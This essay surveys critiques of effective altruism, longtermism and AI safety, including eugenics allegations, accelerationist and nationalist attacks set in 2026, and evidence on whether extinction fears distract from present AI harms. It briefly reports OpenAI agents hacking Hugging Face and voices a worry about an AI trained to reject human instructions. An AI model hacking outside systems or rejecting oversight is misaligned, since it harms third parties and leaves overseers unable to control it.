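In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres recalls coming across one of those messages, a 1996 email by Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London. Gault and Pearson's (2023) *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that he wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites", added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. Globaia mentions other messages that ranked races by intelligence, and says some members worried that journalists would call the movement racist or neo-Nazi.

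Bostrom heard that someone was searching the archive and published the email himself in January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". He said the discussion had been about offensive ways of communicating and that he had apologised within 24 hours. He also called it a moral travesty that people have unequal access to education, food and health care, which can cause differences in cognitive ability. He raised the question of whether genes contribute to such differences between groups, but left it to people who know more about it. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense but favoured wide parental choice, which some bioethicists call liberal eugenics. In August 2023 Oxford University finished an investigation and told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

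Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. The objection is partly fair. Bostrom rejected the email "utterly", which seems to include the claim, but he did not say in the apology whether he thinks there are genetic differences between races.

Critics also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among the possible dangers because less intellectually talented people might have more children and humanity might slowly become less intelligent. An old eugenic worry had clearly reached the study of existential risk. But Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising, and that evolution works too slowly for the problem to matter before other developments make it irrelevant.

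Interest in IQ has continued. Torres cites Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who reported that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. In 2025 Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, defended the psychologist Richard Lynn's very low estimates of average IQ in some African countries as plausible. Lynn openly supported eugenics and stressed genetic causes, while Alexander thought malnutrition, disease and poor schooling could explain much of the gap. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Manifest, a forecasting conference at a rationalist venue in Berkeley, had hosted several speakers known for their views on race or eugenics. Some attendees complained publicly, while others defended the invitations in the name of open debate.

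These cases show that some rationalists take seriously the idea that racial differences in intelligence are hereditary, and that others give them a platform. They do not show how common the idea is, because a critic who looks for offensive statements in any large community will find some.

### Is it one movement?

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), accepts that the label can be useful, since it can help outsiders follow a dispute to know what both sides take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but both believe in elections.

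Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Cosmism is nearly the same as Extropianism, so Brennan suggests leaving it out.

Torres can answer that a single movement may contain bitter disagreements, as Christianity does. In Torres's account, "doomers" like Yudkowsky and accelerationists like Andreessen stand at opposite ends of the same bundle. But belonging to a bundle this broad is a poor guide to what someone will do if it leads one person to build AGI as fast as possible and another to support air strikes on data centres to prevent it.

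Brennan also attacks Torres's politics. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care. This is a good question for Torres, but a person can accept the history in the 2024 paper and still want more growth and better hospitals.

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher who shares his interest in a socialist future, replied to the thesis in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They agree with some of the criticisms, especially those of the billionaires, but think Gebru and Torres treat a varied set of philosophies as one sinister plot. They want the left to develop its own hopeful view of technology. They argued against the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

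Gebru and Torres rely on published books, public statements and reported donations, and their thesis does not require anyone to have plotted in secret, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for it. Hughes and Sennesh make a better point when they say that eugenics also had socialist and feminist supporters. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who helped found the London School of Economics, favoured it, as did Margaret Sanger, who led the campaign for birth control in the United States. If descent from eugenicists discredits transhumanism, it should also discredit much of social reform and family planning.

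### When origins count against an idea

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Galton did much to invent correlation and regression for his studies of heredity. AI ethics researchers now use the same methods to measure discrimination, and Galton's motives do not make their results wrong.

A belief's origins matter when it has no other support. If a friend says a shop is closed and then admits she was guessing, her word is no longer a reason to stay at home, although the shop may be closed anyway. Some early intelligence testers expected poor people and immigrants to do badly and interpreted their results to fit. AI researchers who inherited the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale without examining it have good reason to examine it now, though they may find that some of it is true.

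Longtermism differs because its main arguments are explicit and don't involve heredity. Bostrom's calculation of 10¹⁶ future lives would be the same if everyone had the same IQ. Anyone who wants to refute longtermism has to challenge its premises, as Thorstad does.

*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to the critics. It traces their talk of secular religion to twentieth-century disputes about postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return only after a long golden age on earth. Even if this is right, it does not affect whether the criticisms are sound.

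Gebru and Torres claim that Galton's attitudes have survived among the people who pursue AGI. This answers the charge of fallacy, because it is a claim about the present and doesn't condemn the goal just because Galton was a bad man. A survey could test it by asking members of these communities, and other people of similar age, education and nationality, about race, disability and IQ. If transhumanism passed the attitudes on, they should be more common among transhumanists than among effective altruists who joined to fight malaria.

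Decisions would be better evidence than opinions. A score that deducts points for an ordinary IQ could keep someone from getting a job or a grant, whatever its designers think about race, so it would matter whether anyone used the system Cremer described beyond its trial. How members respond to racism also matters. When Bostrom's email became public, the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and said that all people count equally, while some members defended him on the movement's forum.

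### The thesis in recent research

Scholars of disability and race have taken up the thesis or made similar arguments. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) praises a book about the legacies of eugenics in AI for cutting through both hype and "doomerism". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, relies more directly on Gebru and Torres. It combines their history with the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety's neglect of anti-Black racism is no accident, given the field's origins.

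They also measured the neglect. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model picked out papers that seemed to be about safety or ethics, and a related model reread these and recorded their methods, the harms they mentioned and whether they discussed race. They defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They said which results would count against their argument, such as a rise in research on race at the mainstream conferences where safety was growing.

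No such rise appeared. Safety grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics, but the two kinds of paper differed greatly:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 papers (1.8%) |

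Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing. More than half of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Silva and Oduro found a similar gap in AI companies' safety frameworks. Most of the frameworks set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for racial harm, although Nvidia and Cohere cover discrimination.

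Some of this result follows from the definitions. The model classed papers about social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem, so few papers on race could count as safety. The authors acknowledge this and also examined the papers' vocabulary, regardless of class. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms. Several of the others are the most telling, because the harm they found came from tools that safety researchers use to control models' behavior. These papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training work badly for speakers of African American English.

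The labels contain errors. One author checked 131 cases where the study's model and a second model gave different labels, and agreed with the study's label in 96. Abstracts also leave out much of what papers discuss. But the gap between 11 and 78 per cent is too large for such errors to explain.

It is unclear whether eugenics explains the gap. Thirty-seven per cent of the safety papers described no harm of any kind, and only 28 papers were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If a vision of apocalypse had shaped this research, more of the papers would probably be about an apocalypse. Most of the researchers may just study models without discussing people of any race. Silva and Oduro could test this by comparing safety researchers who have ties to effective altruism or the rationalists with those who don't. If both groups mention race equally rarely,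 the movements' ancestry is probably not the reason.

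## Accelerationist and nationalist attacks on AI safety

Gebru and Torres want companies to stop pursuing AGI. Accelerationists and American nationalists attack many of the people Gebru and Torres criticise, but for trying to slow AGI development. Their claims that delay would lead to more deaths, that safety rules favour large companies and that restraint would let China take the lead are largely factual questions. They also make arguments about power and loyalty, which can't be settled by measurement.

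### Deaths from delay

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as disease and car crashes, so any slowdown will cost lives. He called it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them.

The argument is strongest as a warning that people tend to overlook deaths caused by delay. Newspapers will print the names of a hundred patients killed by a drug that a regulator approved, but if she delays a drug that would have saved a thousand, nobody can identify the people it would have saved, and she will probably keep her job.

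About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent one death in ten, a slowdown that postpones this by a year means six million more deaths. But the delay may also lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. A drop of 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion) would offset those deaths in expectation. Even if AI could prevent every death, a drop of 0.75 points would be enough. So someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would cut the risk by a full point should accept the delay for the sake of people alive today, without any appeal to longtermism, while Andreessen, who thinks the risk is negligible, should not.

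To be justified, the delay must also improve safety. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that slower development would not necessarily be safer. If careful companies slow down and careless ones catch up, patients wait longer for cures and are no safer.

There is little evidence on how many lives faster AI development would save. Amodei predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Townhall's conservative column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) replies that Americans are entitled to ask which diseases have been cured since then. That is a little unfair after two years, because new drugs need long trials in patients however quickly a computer finds them. A better test would be whether drugs found with the newest models do better in trials than drugs found with older ones.

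The harm from a slowdown also depends on which work companies delay. Townhall cites an estimate that developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run their systems for users, and proposes raising this to at least 75 per cent, alongside a national effort to cure cancer. If companies took the extra computing power from work on AI that builds its own successors, slowing that work might bring some cures forward. Accelerationists can reply that those successors might find the cures.

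### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies get regulators to serve company interests. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, Sacks had said in May 2025 that mass unemployment and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence.

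In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a new body to test models before release. He attributed the plan to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences.

The economics behind this complaint are sound. If a mandatory test costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, while a startup may have to close. Rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 per cent for European visitors in the week after enforcement of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, began. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the change faded within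 the year, though it lasted among advertising vendors.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This weakens Sacks's argument, though he could reply that startups grow and that each state may write different rules. Large AI companies also disagree about regulation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped fund a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict rules.

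The blogger thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. This would be odd if the warnings were marketing. But motives don't determine a rule's effects. A sincere regulator can write a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow, and a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Comparing how many new AI developers start up under such rules and elsewhere would be more useful than examining motives.

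### The lead over China

Nationalists argue that if America slows down, the Chinese government will build powerful AI anyway, and Americans cannot hold that government to account. On this view, even someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously should want the more trustworthy country to build it first. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) observes that once the administration treats technological leadership as a national security matter, it can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

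The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A seven-month lead would last seven months if American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept going, or fourteen if American companies halved their pace. It may last somewhat longer in either case, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from.

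This is a good argument against a long pause by America alone, but few people propose one. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, told Fox that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally". The dispute is therefore mainly about whether China would sign an agreement and whether inspectors could verify that it complied, which neither side can know until governments try.

The Trump administration has not always acted as if America's lead over China in AI were decisive. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Amodei, whom nationalists accuse of weakening America, wanted strict limits on such sales. Defenders say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be right, but the sales also help those companies catch up.

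### World government

Peter Thiel, who once funded Yudkowsky's institute, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains great power shortly before the end of the world. Thiel suggested that such a figure would come to power today by talking constantly about catastrophe, and that frightened people would accept a world government that promised them peace and safety. He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the sort of person he had in mind.

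The argument also works without the theology. A body that can stop AI research everywhere must be able to find it everywhere. If the body becomes tyrannical, nobody can flee to another country and no rival state can defeat it. Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that officials would have to watch every chip factory and search for secret ones, perhaps by tracking large draws of electricity. Once they had built this apparatus, they could declare other technologies too dangerous as well. At least one prominent researcher has considered surveillance on this scale, as Bostrom's "freedom tag" shows.

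For now, enforcement could be much less intrusive. Training a leading model takes huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. Nuclear inspections have worked this way for decades without leading to a world government. But the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* points out that engineers also make models more capable without using more computing power. If that continues, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and Thiel's fear will become more reasonable.

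People who study existential risk already count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. They need to show that the powers they want would reduce the risk from AI by more than those powers would increase the risk of tyranny.

### The vanguard and the family

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded and which sells software to the American military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. He argues that their ideas and money have spread through both AI companies and the institutions that hope to govern AI. He says the only thing they agree on about the future is that ordinary people should not control it.

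The comparison to Lenin's party fits some people better than others. Lenin's party lost an election and shut down the elected assembly, whereas someone who asks Congress to pass a law accepts that voters may refuse. The comparison is fairer when applied to people who decided that powerful AI was coming anyway and that they could be trusted to build it. They didn't ask the public, but neither did the accelerationists. Andreessen wants markets to decide which technologies exist, but people who buy nothing from an AI company would still bear the risk.

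Other critics object to effective altruists' loyalties. An essay in Pirate Wires (2026) begins with a parent who loves her daughter's smile more than a stranger's. According to the essay, effective altruists regard this preference as an evolutionary defect and think every sentient being has an equal moral claim. That is close to Singer's view, though many effective altruists demand much less.

But a mother who cares only about her own daughter still has a strong reason to stop a machine that might kill everyone. The objection about loyalty may be a reason to reject effective altruists' advice on charity, but it has no bearing on whether their warnings about AI are sound.

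### September 2026

The Trump administration took up these attacks after a summer of growing public alarm about AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the most advanced AI development.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* reports 170 million views of his post and describes how right-wing accounts began to trace the money behind AI safety groups.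 The Daily Wire complained that Coxon was new to Anthropic and had no highly specialised knowledge. News reports should have made clear that he had joined recently, but the claim that he lacked specialised knowledge is hard to reconcile with three years of pretraining research.

At the end of that week, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Free Press Journal reports that Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported a slower pace and independent oversight. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. Around the same time, Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned and warned that humanity might be running out of time.

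Trump responded on Monday 14 September, the day Sankar's essay appeared. He spoke to a technology conference in Los Angeles over the phone of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and called the idea a hoax. On social media he compared fears of AI to claims of Russian election interference and to his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

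The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it "defective altruism". The department had also been feuding with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

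On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed that a memo against effective altruism was circulating in the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", but its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people behind its network, and accused effective altruists of putting foreigners, shrimp, future people and machine minds ahead of Americans. The memo also covered abortion and veganism, though the adviser did not directly connect either to Dario Amodei.

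Days later Trump brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House, where they agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. This arrangement would make little sense if the danger were a hoax. Sacks doesn't seem to think the danger is a hoax. Freedom Bunker quoted him in December as saying that his "biggest worry" was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

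The campaign continued on 29 October with the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which claimed that effective altruists had planned the push for a slowdown. Much of its evidence concerns shared employers, donors and online accounts, which shows that people were connected but not that they made a plan. In November, The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accused the movement of paying recent graduates to recruit students. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), by contrast, alleges that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the attacks.

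### The replies

Effective altruism had no leader to speak for it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this was a good thing, though it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". According to Khaleej Times, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that effective altruists' ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that his organisation could explain them better. He welcomed the attention because it had made people curious.

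This may be sensible publicity, but it does not answer Sankar's objection. He understands that effective altruists want to restrict AI, and he thinks they have no right to. Singer responded more bluntly, writing that he first took the Defense Department's post for satire and asking how a government that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could be against effectiveness. The administration, however, objected to the movement's views on AI.

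Anthropic's leaders tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". People can decline a label honestly, but many of the company's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. The leaders also conceded something to the critics by treating the association as an embarrassment and leaving others to defend the ideas.

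The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It praised effective altruists for their charity and for predicting how fast AI would advance, and accused their opponents of attacking them personally because that was easier than answering their argument. But it compared them to Lenin. It warned that controlling AI would give them great power, and that many of them in Silicon Valley trust nobody else with it. They worry about a machine that pursues a single wrong goal, and the editorial pointed out that a small group of people can do the same. This is a better version of Sankar's argument because it doesn't require the warnings about AI to be false.

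### Public opinion and the next Congress

Fear of AI seems to extend beyond the "sect" that critics attack. Forlini reports that it seemed to grow despite the attacks, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after he reminded people about competition with China. Such polls don't show that the fear is justified, and voters ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's data, about level with crime.

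Democrats won the midterm elections in November. The Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, notes that a political group backing AI and data-centre rules won all six races in which it spent money. It admits that fewer voters cited AI than corruption, the cost of living, immigration enforcement or the war with Iran. Local votes against data centres were much clearer, but many residents worried about noise and electricity bills.

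Four days after the election, Sacks predicted that Democrats would require federal approval for advanced models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that he feared officials would withhold approval until companies suppressed opinions the officials disliked, leading to "a surveillance and censorship state". Officials could abuse a power to block models. Republican and Democratic senators were already negotiating a bill that would grant this power but let companies challenge decisions in federal court.

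Trump's own officials had used a similar power in June. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everyone. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

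## Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to win rules that suit it. Many AI ethics researchers also believe that talk of extinction helps AI companies, but by letting them escape rules. While legislators discuss machines that might one day kill everyone, employers keep using software that discriminates, and police keep arresting people whom face recognition has misidentified.

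### The case against talking about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four responded within three days in a statement from Gebru's institute (DAIR 2023). They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

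They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". People who think of a chatbot as a mind trust it too readily, and when it does harm they may blame the machine rather than the company that built it. The four wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

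Later that year, Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, added wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination to the list. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats fears of an AI takeover as a symptom of corporate hype. According to a review on Scroll.in, they believe that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom share a religious faith in the technology, and that companies keep control of it while the two sides argue.

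The journalist Karen Hao reached a similar view while reporting on OpenAI for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she says that those who predict utopia and those who predict apocalypse both believe AGI is coming soon and conclude that they must control it themselves. Bianet's *Behind the scenes of the Empire of AI* reports her argument that presenting AI as a choice between utopia and apocalypse hides the industry's ecological damage and exploitation of workers. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's visions of the future treat political problems as technical ones that its own companies offer to solve.

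AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, explains why companies might welcome worry about superintelligence. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp point out that this worry costs a company nothing this year. Its profits are safe if people keep control of AI and no longer matter if they don't. By contrast, a ruling that a company's hiring software discriminates would cost it money now.

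Müller and Spielkamp also doubt that the two concerns can coexist as equals, because they think extinction will always outweigh present harms in longtermist arithmetic. Some prominent people do rank extinction first. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

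The 2023 letter weakens the point about profits, because it asked companies to stop training their best models. Talk of extinction costs a company little if nobody acts on it, but such a pause would cost far more than an audit of hiring software.

### Does fear sell AI?

Hanna and Bender call companies' warnings about extinction "glorified press releases". A carmaker could similarly advertise an engine by warning that the car may be too fast for ordinary roads.

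In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes how fear of extinction could attract money. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when a product fails to do what its sellers promised. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so hardly any present result can count against it, and funding continues. Investors in a company that promises to make AI safe can also present a risky bet as a duty to humanity. But the paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it doesn't measure how much money fear has brought in.

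Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find no evidence that talk of extinction has attracted investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, could explain both the investment and the fear. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

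The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because being deadly doesn't make a cigarette more useful, whereas a machine that could outwit humanity could presumably also do routine work such as accounting. To test whether fear sells AI, someone could show investors or business customers a real product announcement, with the warning about catastrophe removed for half of them, and ask how much they would pay. Until someone does, the claim is a plausible guess about some announcements, but it doesn't explain well why researchers with nothing to sell are afraid.

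### Public concern

Even if fear of extinction helps to sell AI, it may not draw attention away from anything else. It is a distraction only if it deprives work on present harms of something that work would otherwise have had, such as public concern, researchers' time, donors' money or a place in the law. Evidence about one of these is little guide to the others. For example, voters may keep worrying about deepfakes while their parliament debates rogue AI.

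The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

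They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not much in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

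The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The P values in brackets, adjusted for the number of tests, show how likely chance alone is to produce a difference at least that large. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
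| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect there could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a large effect on this rating, at least among Americans straight after they read the headlines. All four groups in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

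*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took the result as proof that the distraction claim ["simply is not true"].

That claim is stronger than the experiments can support. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate them all highly. Someone who has to choose which petition to sign or which candidate to support can't do that. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while the critics are talking about years of coverage. Because Hoes and Gilardi chose what participants read, they could not detect newspapers printing stories about extinction instead of wrongful arrests, which may be the most likely kind of distraction. A researcher could look for this by counting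 newspaper stories on each subject before and after a sudden burst of extinction news, such as Coxon's resignation.

Fear of extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern about AI. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and they did not test whether one worry reduces another. But if they are right, campaigners who lead with extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

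The evidence therefore weakens the claim that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. It does not show how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulation, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Research effort

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used lists of keywords and then a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

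Safety and ethics researchers are also somewhat further apart in their collaborations than would be expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five collaborations links 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the authors' labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

Their claim that contact depends on a tiny elite is less convincing. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the groups, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration comes from the structure of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. Half of the authors with two or more papers had also used keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated camps.

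The separation between safety and ethics research doesn't show that one distracts from the other. Heart surgeons and dentists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean one group is taking the other's patients. Finding out whether safety research has grown at the expense of ethics research requires looking at how ethics research has fared.

Ethics research grew alongside safety research, according to Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same years, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, faster than the conferences grew. But at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, the share of papers on ethics fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while the share on safety reached 6.4 per cent.

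Safety research has not replaced ethics research, though ethics research might have grown faster without it. Some of the people who now study how to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers might otherwise have studied whether chatbots treat people fairly. If so, fear of extinction probably did not draw them away, since so few of the safety papers are about catastrophe. Commercial demand for well-behaved chatbots would explain their choice at least as well.

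Researchers could settle much of this dispute by following individual careers. Among people who published on ethics before 2022, they could compare those whose universities later received large AI safety grants with similar people elsewhere. If the first group moved into safety more often and nobody replaced them, the critics would be right that concern about extinction draws research away from present harms.

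### Funding

AlgorithmWatch says that longtermists and effective altruists receive "outsized resources". Its position paper cites a 2023 estimate that Coefficient Giving had directed $336 million to AI safety. Groups that work on present harms receive much less. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000.

A large funding gap doesn't show that one side's money would otherwise have gone to the other. If Moskovitz stopped worrying about AI, he would probably spend more on malaria rather than give the money to Gebru's institute. The claim that one side takes money from the other is more plausible for donors who might support either kind of work, such as general foundations and governments.

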